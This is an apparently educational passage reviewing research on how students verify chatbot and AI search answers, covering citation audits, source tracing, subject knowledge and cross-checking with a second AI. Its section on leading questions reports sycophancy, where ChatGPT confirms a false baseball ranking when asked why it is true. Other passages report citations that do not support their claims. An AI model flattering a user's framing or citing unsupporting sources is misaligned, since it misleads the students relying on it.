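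The more useful question now is whether the source supports the claim, and several audits have measured how often it does. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending Google searches in March and April 2026, about half of them about sport. They split the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and had an AI model compare each one with the cited pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 3,611 health questions in September 2026. Wu and colleagues published an earlier audit in 2025 that included GPT-4o with web search, and *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises it.

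| Audit | Answers it examined | Share of claims that the cited sources supported |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search | about 70% |
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, trending searches | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, health questions | about 57% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Three models, biomedical research questions | 37% fully, 47% partly |

These numbers can't be used to rank the systems, because the audits asked different questions and checked the answers more or less strictly. Two of them examined the same Google product less than six months apart and got 89% and 57%. Agnoli and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the earlier audit's simpler questions and partly to differences in the checking software. Their own software was stricter than human readers, so they corrected for that, which left a wide margin of error, from 45% to 69%. In Xu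 and colleagues' audit, people agreed with the software on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. In schoolwork, links will probably be more dependable for simple questions, such as the date of a match, than for complicated ones, such as the causes of a disease.

Even at the best of these rates, many answers have a problem somewhere. The overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained about 13 claims each. If the unsupported 11% were scattered at random, only about 22% of overviews would have none. Unsupported claims probably cluster in particular overviews, so the true share with none is likely to be higher. Students do best to trace the two or three claims their essay depends on.

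The links fail partly because of how these systems produce them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also summarises a study by Van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the inside of a model that retrieves documents and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's system may sometimes write an answer first and find matching pages afterwards, though their data can't confirm this.

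They also found no relationship between how well the links supported an overview and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. Overviews with no links scored about as well as the rest (40% and 39% of the available points for accuracy and completeness). A student who rejects every claim with a bad link will therefore under-rely on AI, because many of those claims are true.

Google's AI summaries matter for schools because children see them without choosing to. Three-quarters of American teenagers and children aged roughly 8 to 12 use the AI answers in search results, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026). For that assessment, researchers tested Google's AI Overview and its chatbot-like AI Mode between May and July 2026, using accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Of the more than 2,100 citations examined, 29% led to platforms with no editorial accountability,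 such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, and only 30% led to government agencies, universities or peer-reviewed research. All the links looked alike. Students can't judge a source by its platform alone, since a museum can post a video on YouTube, so they have to open the link to find out who posted it.

The researchers also repeated history questions word for word. In 43% of cases, the answers differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective. One answer to "who created the first accurate world map" focused on Europeans, while another included a wider range of mapmakers. Most of the history answers were adequate, so the differences were often in what they covered. These differences still make classroom checking harder, because two students who ask the same question may need to trace different claims, and their teacher can't know what either student read.

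Common Sense Media gave both features its lowest rating. Google objected to the design of the tests, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026). The objection applies to the whole assessment, which was mostly about children's safety. Anyone can repeat the history test by typing the same question twice.

It is less clear whether AI Overviews cite worse sources than an ordinary search finds. Xu and colleagues found that they cite better ones, with an average credibility of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.61 for the other results on the first page. Agnoli and colleagues found that they cite slightly worse ones on four of six measures. The results may differ partly because Xu and colleagues rated websites with an index that had no score for about 40% of the cited pages, many of them on social platforms. Agnoli and colleagues instead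 checked individual pages for details such as named authors, dates and funding.

### Whether readers open the links

A link is useful for checking only if someone opens it, and AI summaries seem to discourage that. In a randomized field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users were no more satisfied with the overviews than without them. Another study they cite estimates that the overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Many CTRL-F students learned to check Wikipedia first, and greater use of it was one of the largest gains in the Canadian trial.

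Those figures are for the general public, and not clicking a link doesn't always mean failing to check an answer. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to read further. Agnoli and colleagues, citing the Pew Research Center, say more directly that people rarely compare an overview with its sources.

Adding links to an AI answer may not be enough to make people learn as they would from an ordinary web search. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Participants learned about a topic from either an AI summary or ordinary web search, then wrote advice for a friend. The AI group spent less time with the results and reported learning less deeply, even when the core facts were the same and even when the summary included live web links. In one experiment, 1,501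 other people judged the advice without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to the work that a summary removes. People who search the web have to find several pages and combine the information themselves, and they learn from doing so. The experiments are only indirect evidence about checking, because they measured learning and not whether participants caught errors. PsyPost adds that participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, so people with more at stake might behave differently. But a student who wants to finish tonight's homework may not be so different from a paid participant.

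People check when someone requires it and gives them time. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 college students to use ChatGPT, a search engine or both for a task about the rules for online purchases. They told all the students to check relevant claims. Of the 32 who had both tools, 78% opened and compared at least two independent outside sources. The study doesn't show how often students follow links by choice, because it was a laboratory task with an eye tracker running and the group with ChatGPT alone could not open outside pages.

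Together with the Canadian finding that students preferred good strategies but didn't use them, this suggests that teachers should make tracing part of the assignment. A teacher could ask students to copy out the sentence in the source that supports each main claim. A list of links would not be enough, because students can copy it from the AI answer without opening the links.

### Errors that tracing misses

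Tracing is poor at catching omissions, which are common. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for missing content and 11% were for incorrect statements.

In Common Sense Media's history test, researchers ran 36 queries about Rosalind Franklin's part in discovering the structure of DNA. Most answers correctly mentioned her X-ray work and the image Photo 51. Only one gave systemic reasons why she didn't receive credit, rather than circumstances specific to her case. A student could trace every sentence in the other 35 answers without learning that historians also discuss systemic reasons, so reading one good biography would help more than tracing.

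Some claims come with no source for students to trace. About a fifth of the statements in the overviews Agnoli and colleagues studied were factual claims without a citation. Overviews with no sources at all were most common for the riskiest questions, at 18%, compared with 6% for the least risky. When a claim has no source, students have to go back to lateral reading and search for the claim themselves.

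Source tracing is hardest when poor sources agree. AI Overviews cite about eight pages on average, and a student who finds the same claim in several of them may reasonably feel reassured, even if the pages copied one another or were written by AI. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an audit of 19,154 pages cited by AI systems, in which detection software labelled about 16% as AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, so the figure is rough, but students may be checking one AI answer against another without knowing it. Summarising makes the problem worse, because a point that many pages repeat is more likely to be included than a well-founded objection that appears on only one. Students therefore need to count original sources rather than links, since eight articles based on the same mistaken press release count as one source.

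## Subject knowledge: when students can judge an answer themselves

Students can catch some errors without looking anything up. If a chatbot says that a 60-kilogram runner weighs 60 newtons, a student who remembers a little mechanics can reject the answer, because weight in newtons is nearly ten times mass in kilograms. Educators disagree about how far students can rely on this. Hal Abelson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tells students who come across "something that sounds fishy" to consider that it may not be true. Wineburg and Ziv (2024), in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, reply that students are in school because they don't know much yet, so they are "in the least position to know if something sounds fishy".

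One of the two had asked a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolution began. According to the answer, an unknown British soldier started the fighting, and two or three British soldiers died. In fact, nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier was killed. Wineburg and Ziv want students to search for such claims instead of judging them by whether they sound right.

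People disagree partly because an answer can "sound wrong" in two ways. Its tone may seem off, or it may conflict with something the student knows. Judging by tone is only surface inspection, and the case for using subject knowledge is much stronger. Checking an answer against that knowledge takes seconds and works when there is nothing to look up. For example, no website will have the exact answer to a word problem a teacher made up last night, or the exact fix for a student's own 40-line program that keeps crashing.

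Subject knowledge can also help students notice omissions, which source tracing tends to miss. Suppose a chatbot solves *x*² = 5*x* by dividing both sides by *x* and answers *x* = 5. A student who substitutes 5 into the equation will find that it works, but 0 is also a solution, and the chatbot lost it by dividing by *x*. A student who knows that a quadratic equation can have two solutions will look for the second one.

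Wineburg and Ziv's argument is strongest for errors that don't conflict with anything the student already believes. To someone who has never read about Lexington, two or three deaths sounds plausible for a skirmish. A false belief can do more harm than no knowledge, because a student who believes that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones may reject a correct answer.

Abelson's advice still has some use for beginners, who can turn to a search engine when they doubt an answer. Wrong answers that they don't doubt are a harder problem.

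### When nothing sounds wrong

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could check its answers against an online textbook and search engines, and were offered a small bonus for reporting problems. They still had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants who encountered the errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none.

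This was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed from the start, but a gap of at least 30 points is hard to explain by that alone. Some participants saw no need to check when the chatbot's answer matched what they already thought, and others assumed it knew better than they did. People who knew less about statistics beforehand had larger drops.

The result fits Wineburg and Ziv's view of beginners but casts some doubt on their remedy, because these learners had search engines and mostly didn't catch the errors. Training might help, but students would still need a reason to start searching, and beginners who wait until something seems wrong will often wait too long. They would do better to check whatever the rest of their work depends on, however plausible it looks.

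Beginners can do some checking by reasoning if the answer is short enough to follow. In a second quasi-experiment, reported in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a less wordy chatbot helped learners detect logical errors, although they consulted other resources no more than before. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led them to adopt fewer wrong answers but had mixed effects on how much they learned.

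A long conversation may be riskier than a single answer. In *The Yes-Bot Problem*, Mishra (2025) argues that a chatbot may agree with a student's small mistake and then build on it, and that students with weak foundations are the least able to notice that they have gone wrong. The experiment Mishra comments on covered only single exchanges, so it did not test whether errors grow this way.

### When students know the subject

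Students who have taken the relevant course can do far better. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four solutions to physics problems, two right and two wrong, all written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones. Their pooled answers give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2.2 and a bias (*c*) of about 0.30, which means they distinguished right from wrong solutions well and leaned towards rejecting them.

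Knowledge shouldn't get all the credit for the difference from the statistics learners, because the tasks differed too. Deutsch and Oca asked their students whether each solution was correct, whereas the statistics learners had to notice errors while trying to learn something else. The study also used only four problems, and 12 of the 16 wrongful rejections came from one question about electricity and magnetism. Students who used AI more often judged the solutions less accurately (a rank correlation of −0.36). Frequent use may harm students' judgement, or weaker students may use AI more often, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

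Deutsch and Oca required students to have taken a relevant course but did not test what they remembered from it. Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Unreflected Acceptance*, gave students a physics test and then four hard problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, chosen because ChatGPT could not solve them directly. The 27 students who used ChatGPT rated 47% of its answers as good, while physicists judged about 22% correct. Students who did better on the first test tended to score higher on the problems (Kendall's τ = 0.37), but the average was 1.04 points out of 12. Twelve students who used a search engine instead averaged 1.83. Most of them took part online and the others in person, so the comparison is rough. The version of ChatGPT was also much weaker than today's.

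Another study from early 2023 comes closer to measuring whether students can tell correct answers from flawed ones. Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, gave 97 students three questions with four answers each, all labelled as ChatGPT's. For each question, ChatGPT had produced three flawed answers and the researchers had written a correct one. Before seeing the answers, students estimated how many points they would have earned on each question in an exam. On the easy and medium questions, those who expected to do well saw a wider gap in accuracy between the correct answer and the others.

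The hard question was why scraps of paper gather in the middle of the bottom of a glass after someone stirs the water. One ChatGPT answer was that the scraps are heavier than water and come to rest in the middle through a "natural balancing of the currents". Students rated it nearly as accurate as the correct explanation, which is that friction at the bottom sets up a flow towards the centre. The wrong answer is right about the weight of the paper but doesn't explain why the scraps move inwards. To notice that, a student needs some fluid mechanics or the habit of asking exactly what an explanation explains.

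Subject knowledge may help students accept right answers at least as much as it helps them reject wrong ones. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems with chatbot advice that was good for eight problems and deliberately flawed for six. Students who rated their programming knowledge higher made better decisions overall (*r* = 0.37) and rejected less of the good advice (*r* = −0.44). But neither their knowledge ratings nor their self-rated AI literacy significantly predicted how often they followed the bad advice.

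The study doesn't rule out that knowledge helps against bad advice, since the students rated their own knowledge and a sample of only 50 would probably miss a weak relationship. The finding about good advice matters more as AI systems improve. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyses 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quiz problems. In 46, students ignored correct suggestions and answered wrongly. In another 66, they followed correct guidance and still got the problem wrong, so recognising good advice was not enough for them to use it correctly.

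A student's caution may also hide a lack of knowledge. Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, asked 20 trainee physics teachers in Montevideo to work out the electric field of a charged rod. The trainees listed what they would look for in a classmate's solution, tried the problem in small groups, and then each asked a chatbot. Every chatbot solution was correct. After one reading, none of the trainees accepted the solution outright, 16 leaned towards accepting it after a check or two, and four did not accept it.

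Of the 20 trainees who gave these verdicts, eight had solved the problem at least partly and could examine signs, units and the logic of the method. The other 12 had trouble following the mathematics, and one wrote that "I do not understand the integration steps", so a count of the verdicts would overstate how many trainees could check the solution. These 12 were sensible to hold back, but they couldn't finish the check themselves. They needed a lesson on integrals, and the comparison showed them where they had stopped understanding. Because no solution was wrong and there was no comparison group, the study can't show that trying the problem first helps trainees tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

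### Knowing better and believing it anyway

Even students who know the right answer may accept a wrong one, which psychologists call knowledge neglect. In *Knowledge neglect*, Fazio (2020) gives the example of people who know that Moscow is the capital of Russia but don't notice the error when they read that it is St. Petersburg, and later think the false statement is correct.

Lisa Fazio and colleagues examined a related effect in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, because it is easier to process the second time. Researchers had assumed this would not happen with claims people knew to be false, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes one of the experiments, in which 39 participants judged 176 statements, half true and half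 false. Half dealt with common knowledge and half with obscure facts, such as Billy the Kid's surname. Participants had seen half the statements earlier in the session.

Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew better. Their modelling suggested that people sometimes go by how easily a statement reads, even when they have the relevant knowledge. The effect appears in people aged from 5 to 80, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, so there is no reason to think schoolchildren are exempt. But the effect isn't inevitable, since older adults in *Competing cues* (Brashier, Umanath and colleagues, 2017) relied on their knowledge even when a false statement felt easy to process.

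Applying this to chatbots requires an extra assumption, because the experiments made statements easier to process by repeating them, while a chatbot's answer is easy to read because it is well written. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports that other ways of making statements easier to process, such as changing their visual contrast, have had mixed effects on belief. The example of the Russian capital is closer to what happens when a student skims an answer. A sensible precaution is to have students write down what they already know, or a rough estimate, before they read the chatbot's answer, so that they have something specific to compare it with.

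Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey found that many students judge answers by impression. The computer engineering students surveyed mostly reported errors in programming and other technical subjects, where they had the training to notice mistakes and could often run the code. One described Arduino code that looked correct but failed when tested. The students may have missed errors about history or medicine.

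Shoufan and Esmaeil describe a "verification paradox" in which people accept AI suggestions more readily when a task is hard, just when they most want help and are least able to check the suggestions. They base this on earlier research, not on their survey. In one study they cite, medical trainees detected AI fabrications with 55% accuracy overall and 44% in complex cases. A student struggling with the hardest problem on a worksheet is in much the same position as a trainee with a complex case.

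### Whether AI use wears away the knowledge

Students will also be less able to check answers from their own knowledge if they stop acquiring that knowledge. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of this in ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which a student has to solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. Causes other than AI, such as weaker preparation after the pandemic, should have changed how students worked on both kinds of problem.

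The researchers analysed 3.2 million attempts from 2015 to 2025. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31% among high school students, 27% among college students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. For high school and college students, that meant a drop from about four minutes per word problem to less than three, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*.

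Students who work faster may still learn as much, so the researchers also examined college placement tests on the same platform. Response times on word problems fell in unsupervised tests but not in supervised ones. To measure retention, the researchers used 6,698 answers from supervised tests to questions that the software had assigned at random. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems in these tests. In unsupervised tests, they rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were getting answers from AI.

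A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer would take a student from 80% of questions right to only 75%, because the odds would drop from 4:1 to 3:1. FutureEd reports a much larger drop in raw scores, from about 80% to about 60%. That figure does not come from the statistical model, which adjusts for the question and the date and compares word problems with graph problems. The model's estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall.

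Rismanchian and colleagues could not observe whether students used AI. The study times and the retention results come from different groups of students, so the data can't show whether the students who rushed word problems later failed test questions. Placement scores reflect earlier schooling and familiarity with the test as well as practice on the platform. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of a cause other than AI use whose effect would be limited to one kind of problem, grow for almost three years, and disappear from response times when students were supervised.

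A randomized experiment with about 1,000 high school students, which Rismanchian and colleagues cite, makes the explanation more believable. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised students' scores by 48% during mathematics practice but lowered them by 17% on a later exam without AI. Melumad and Yun's finding that people learn less deeply from AI summaries than from web search also supports the explanation.

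None of these studies tested whether students became worse at checking AI answers. But a student who can't set up a word problem can't check a chatbot's solution by redoing it, so students who lose the first skill probably lose the second too. When students start using AI may matter more than whether they use it. Tiffany Li, who led the statistics experiments, suggests introducing chatbots only after students have learned the basics of a concept. FutureEd notes that carefully designed AI tutors, which withhold the answer until students have reasoned their way through, have improved achievement in controlled experiments.

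### An equation and a date

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to solve 3(*x* − 4) = 2*x* + 5. The chatbot rewrites it as 3*x* − 4 = 2*x* + 5 and concludes that *x* = 9. Working alone, the student puts 9 into the original equation and gets 15 on the left and 23 on the right, so the answer is wrong. The student then redoes the first line and sees that the chatbot multiplied *x* by 3 but not the 4. The line should read 3*x* − 12 = 2*x* + 5, which gives *x* = 17, and putting 17 into the original equation makes both sides equal 39. A current chatbot would rarely get an equation this easy wrong, but the same check works for harder ones.

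The same student then asks when the Battle of Lexington took place, and the chatbot answers 18 April 1775, a day too early. The student knows that the Americans declared independence in July 1776, so it makes sense that a battle that began the revolution took place in 1775. The date will seem even more convincing if the student also remembers that Paul Revere rode to warn of the British advance on the night of 18 April. The student can't find the error by reasoning from these facts and has no equation to check the answer with, so they have to look up the date in an encyclopedia.

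## Using one AI system to check another

Students can't look up a doubtful claim until they know what to look for, and beginners often don't. Mike Caulfield, who developed SIFT, suggests asking a chatbot. His *Teaching Critical Reasoning with AI* works through the example of a TikTok video about the Wright brothers.

The speaker in the video has found a 1928 newspaper article reporting that the US government had spent billions on aeronautics since 1899. The Wrights started work on their aeroplane in 1899, flew it in 1903 and, according to the official history, first asked the government for money in 1905. The speaker concludes that the government was secretly paying for the work from the start. Caulfield expects almost no students to see the flaw in this argument.

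He gave a transcript to Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, and asked it to evaluate the article as evidence of secret funding. Claude answered that the article showed the army had spent over $1 billion since 1899 and the navy nearly $350 million since 1912, but not how much of this was spent before 1903, what it paid for, or whether any of it went to the Wrights. The period also included the First World War, when military aviation grew enormously.

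Caulfield then chose which of these points to pursue. The war made the total useless as a guide to spending in 1899, so he wanted to know what else the army was funding before 1903. He asked Claude for a Google query, and several of the queries it suggested included the name of Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. Caulfield ran one of the searches himself and found a Smithsonian record of funding for Langley in 1898. Langley's aircraft failed in public days before the Wrights' succeeded. His funding is an ordinary explanation for the early spending, so the article is not evidence of secret payments to the Wrights.

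Claude supplied questions and search terms, but the decisive fact came from the Smithsonian. Caulfield splits the work this way because he finds chatbots good at outlining a subject and weaker on obscure details. An expert chose the right question from Claude's list, whereas a student might have spent the lesson on another point Claude mentioned, whether the billion dollars was adjusted for inflation. Caulfield suggests showing a class the whole list and asking which line of inquiry looks most productive.

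### SIFT with a chatbot

In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, Caulfield turns this approach into a draft routine, "SIFT for AI". Students put the claim into a chatbot, ask about the evidence, ask for better sources, and then read those sources themselves, outside the chatbot. Investigating whoever shared the claim is no longer an early step. Caulfield argues that claims now mostly arrive in videos by people with no institution behind them, so looking up the speaker is like "fact-checking the mailman". He says he would like to test the routine but lacks the resources. The routine builds partly on work that Google funded.

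Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* describes a classroom exercise about a study that supposedly found that chocolate improves memory. Students first follow the chatbot's links, often through a news page, to the original article, whose highlights mention flavanols but not chocolate. They then complete a prompt that begins "Evaluate the evidence for the claim that" and asks for a table of evidence, rebuttals and ratings of strength. Wording the claim is part of the exercise, since "this study shows chocolate increases recall" and "eating chocolate improves memory" need different evidence. Students discuss in pairs which evidence they find convincing and what to investigate next.

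Caulfield responds to the objection that the chatbot is doing the thinking by arguing that beginners could never come up with these lines of inquiry themselves, but can explore and judge them once they see them. This is plausible for the questions but less so for the ratings, because a student who can't tell a strong study from a weak one can't tell whether the chatbot has rated them correctly, and may simply copy its ratings.

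Common Sense's *How to SIFT with AI* is a 45-minute lesson that keeps SIFT's original four steps. Students investigate an AI-written article that looks credible. They use AI to find sources and evidence against the article's claims, then check the AI's output against the original source. They also practise looking for evidence against something they want to be true. This is a lot to cover in 45 minutes. Caulfield has seen strong results from two 45-minute sessions on SIFT, but says the best programmes took about seven hours.

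### A trial in Taiwan

*Effects of Generative AI-Assisted Media Literacy Instruction on Learning Achievement* (Lin, Chang and Lin) tested a chatbot with 56 fifth- and sixth-grade students at one elementary school. Two classes checked news stories with Microsoft Copilot, while the other two used the Taiwan FactCheck Center's website and Google. The same teacher taught the 120-minute programme to all four classes. Before and after the programme, students judged whether ten stories were real or fake.

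The Copilot group's average rose from 55.0 to 87.5 out of 100, while the other group's rose from 61.4 to 65.4. Adjusted for first-test scores, the gap was about 22 points, or roughly 1.5 standard deviations. That is a large effect for two hours' work, and more than three times the average in Fendt and colleagues' meta-analysis of teaching people to judge sources.

Lin and colleagues don't say whether students could use Copilot during the final test. If they could, the scores may reflect how well Copilot recognises stories that had already circulated online, and the students may have learned little. The researchers also didn't test the students again later, although they warn that the benefits of a new classroom technology often fade within two to six weeks.

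The test also favoured suspicious students, because seven of the ten stories were fake. A student who called everything fake would have scored 70, which is better than the average in the group without Copilot. The Copilot group averaged 87.5, so it must have recognised some of the real stories too. The teacher showed this group how to word and refine its questions, but the study doesn't describe the other group getting similar coaching in how to search. Young children who struggle with search terms may well find a chatbot easier, but the trial can't separate that advantage from the effect of the coaching.

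A longer study did test adults without the tool. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge news headlines with pictures in three sessions over four weeks. Participants judged some items alone, discussed them with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, and then judged new items alone. The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because participants missed more fakes.

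These results don't establish that the AI damaged participants' judgement. Everyone used it, so there was no comparison group, and tiredness may have played a part. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, didn't improve, but it fell by a smaller amount that chance could explain. The researchers had also removed in advance the items that the AI got wrong, so participants had a nearly ideal tutor and still learned no lasting skill.

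### When the AI checker is wrong

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with a less reliable checker, ChatGPT 3.5. In the experiment, 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but of the 20 true ones it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13.

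DeVerna and colleagues found that seeing ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans improved it by 18 points. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false. Belief in false headlines rose by nine points when its verdict was uncertain, so some people seem to have read "I can't confirm this" as mild support.

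*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 people judged claims that were deliberately hard to assess. Some saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and others saw passages from Wikipedia. Either kind of help raised accuracy from 59% to almost 75%, but people took one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the passages. People who saw both were right 43% of the time on those claims, which was still worse than with the passages alone.

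One group saw ChatGPT's best case for each claim beside its best case against, which is close to what Caulfield recommends. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. At those rates, showing both sides improves accuracy overall only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. Today's models are much better, and Caulfield also sends students to the sources, so this figure isn't enough to judge whether his routine works. But it is a reason to test the routine on true claims as well as false ones.

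More recent results are better on average. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied Grok and Perplexity, two AI systems that people use to check posts on the social network X. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both had checked, and for 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Some of that disagreement is probably because some posts are hard to rate. In *Fact-check?* (2026), Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of a sample of 188 posts, about as often as the professionals agreed with one another (59.3%).

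Web search has not made AI checkers dependable on political claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models on more than 6,000 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Even models that could reason at length and search the web needed to be given selected evidence to check the claims reliably. The models had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*), which made the task harder than most school questions.

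People still trust a second AI too readily. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 adults to judge AI-written answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw three relevant passages, and the third read an AI's explanation. The researchers told the third group that "a different AI" would check each answer, but they used the same model that had produced the answers and prompted it to justify whatever answer it received.

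The table gives approximate acceptance rates, calculated from each group's average accuracy and overall acceptance.

| What people could consult | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 65 points |
| AI explanation | 98% | 59% | 39 points |

The explanation made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Their ability to tell the two apart (sensitivity, *d′*) differed much less, at about 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, so most of the change was in response bias. A student checking homework with the explanation would still miss more than half of the errors. People who read the passages instead took only about eight seconds longer per answer and caught about twice as many errors.

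### When two systems count as two sources

Agreement between two chatbots is good evidence that an answer is right only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1% of questions and both right on 81%, so an answer they agree on has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If half of each chatbot's errors are shared, that chance rises to 5.6%. If all are shared, it is 10%, the same as with one chatbot.

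*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Choosing a chatbot from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

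Shared training data is one likely reason AI systems make the same mistakes, because an error that many websites repeat can end up in every model. Web search can also lead to shared mistakes, since two chatbots may summarise the same mistaken article. In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims from the news more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

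A second AI system is a more useful check when it works from a source the first did not use. In Si and colleagues' study, ChatGPT judged 59.5% of claims correctly on its own and 78% when given passages from Wikipedia. A student could therefore paste a museum's page into the second system and ask whether the page supports the first system's answer. The page provides independent evidence, and the student can read the relevant sentence to confirm the verdict. Disagreement is useful even between similar systems, because two contradictory answers can't both be right and the student knows which claim to check first.

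### Questions that invite agreement

Chatbots tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. A student's prompt can trigger this without the student noticing. Si and colleagues gave ChatGPT a false claim that Joe Torre ranked third for career wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT wrote that Wikipedia ranked him third when asked to explain why the claim was true, but fifth, the correct rank, when asked to explain why it was false. A student who asked only the first question would have received a confident wrong answer that cited Wikipedia.

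In *Critical Thinking with AI Mode #44*, Caulfield recommends entering the claim on its own or with a neutral "analyze this claim", so that the wording doesn't signal which side the student favours. The student then asks about the evidence for and against the claim. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield reports that almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers in more than a thousand tests of Google's AI Mode. He scored those tests with an automatic grader he built himself, so people still need to confirm the finding by checking the answers against sources.

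Asking an AI system to find mistakes can also mislead. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), AI models reviewed AI-generated material for errors. When the same kind of model had produced the material, 374 of the problems the reviewer reported were real and 1,106 were false alarms. When a different model did the reviewing, 771 were real and 1,988 were false alarms. In both cases, nearly three-quarters of the reported problems were false alarms. A student who deleted everything a second chatbot criticised would lose a lot of correct work.

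### What the student still has to do

Students should make their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of working, using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting false headlines. In the first, people saw the AI's advice before deciding. In the second, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person who had not seen the AI's answer settled any disagreement. The second approach did better in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

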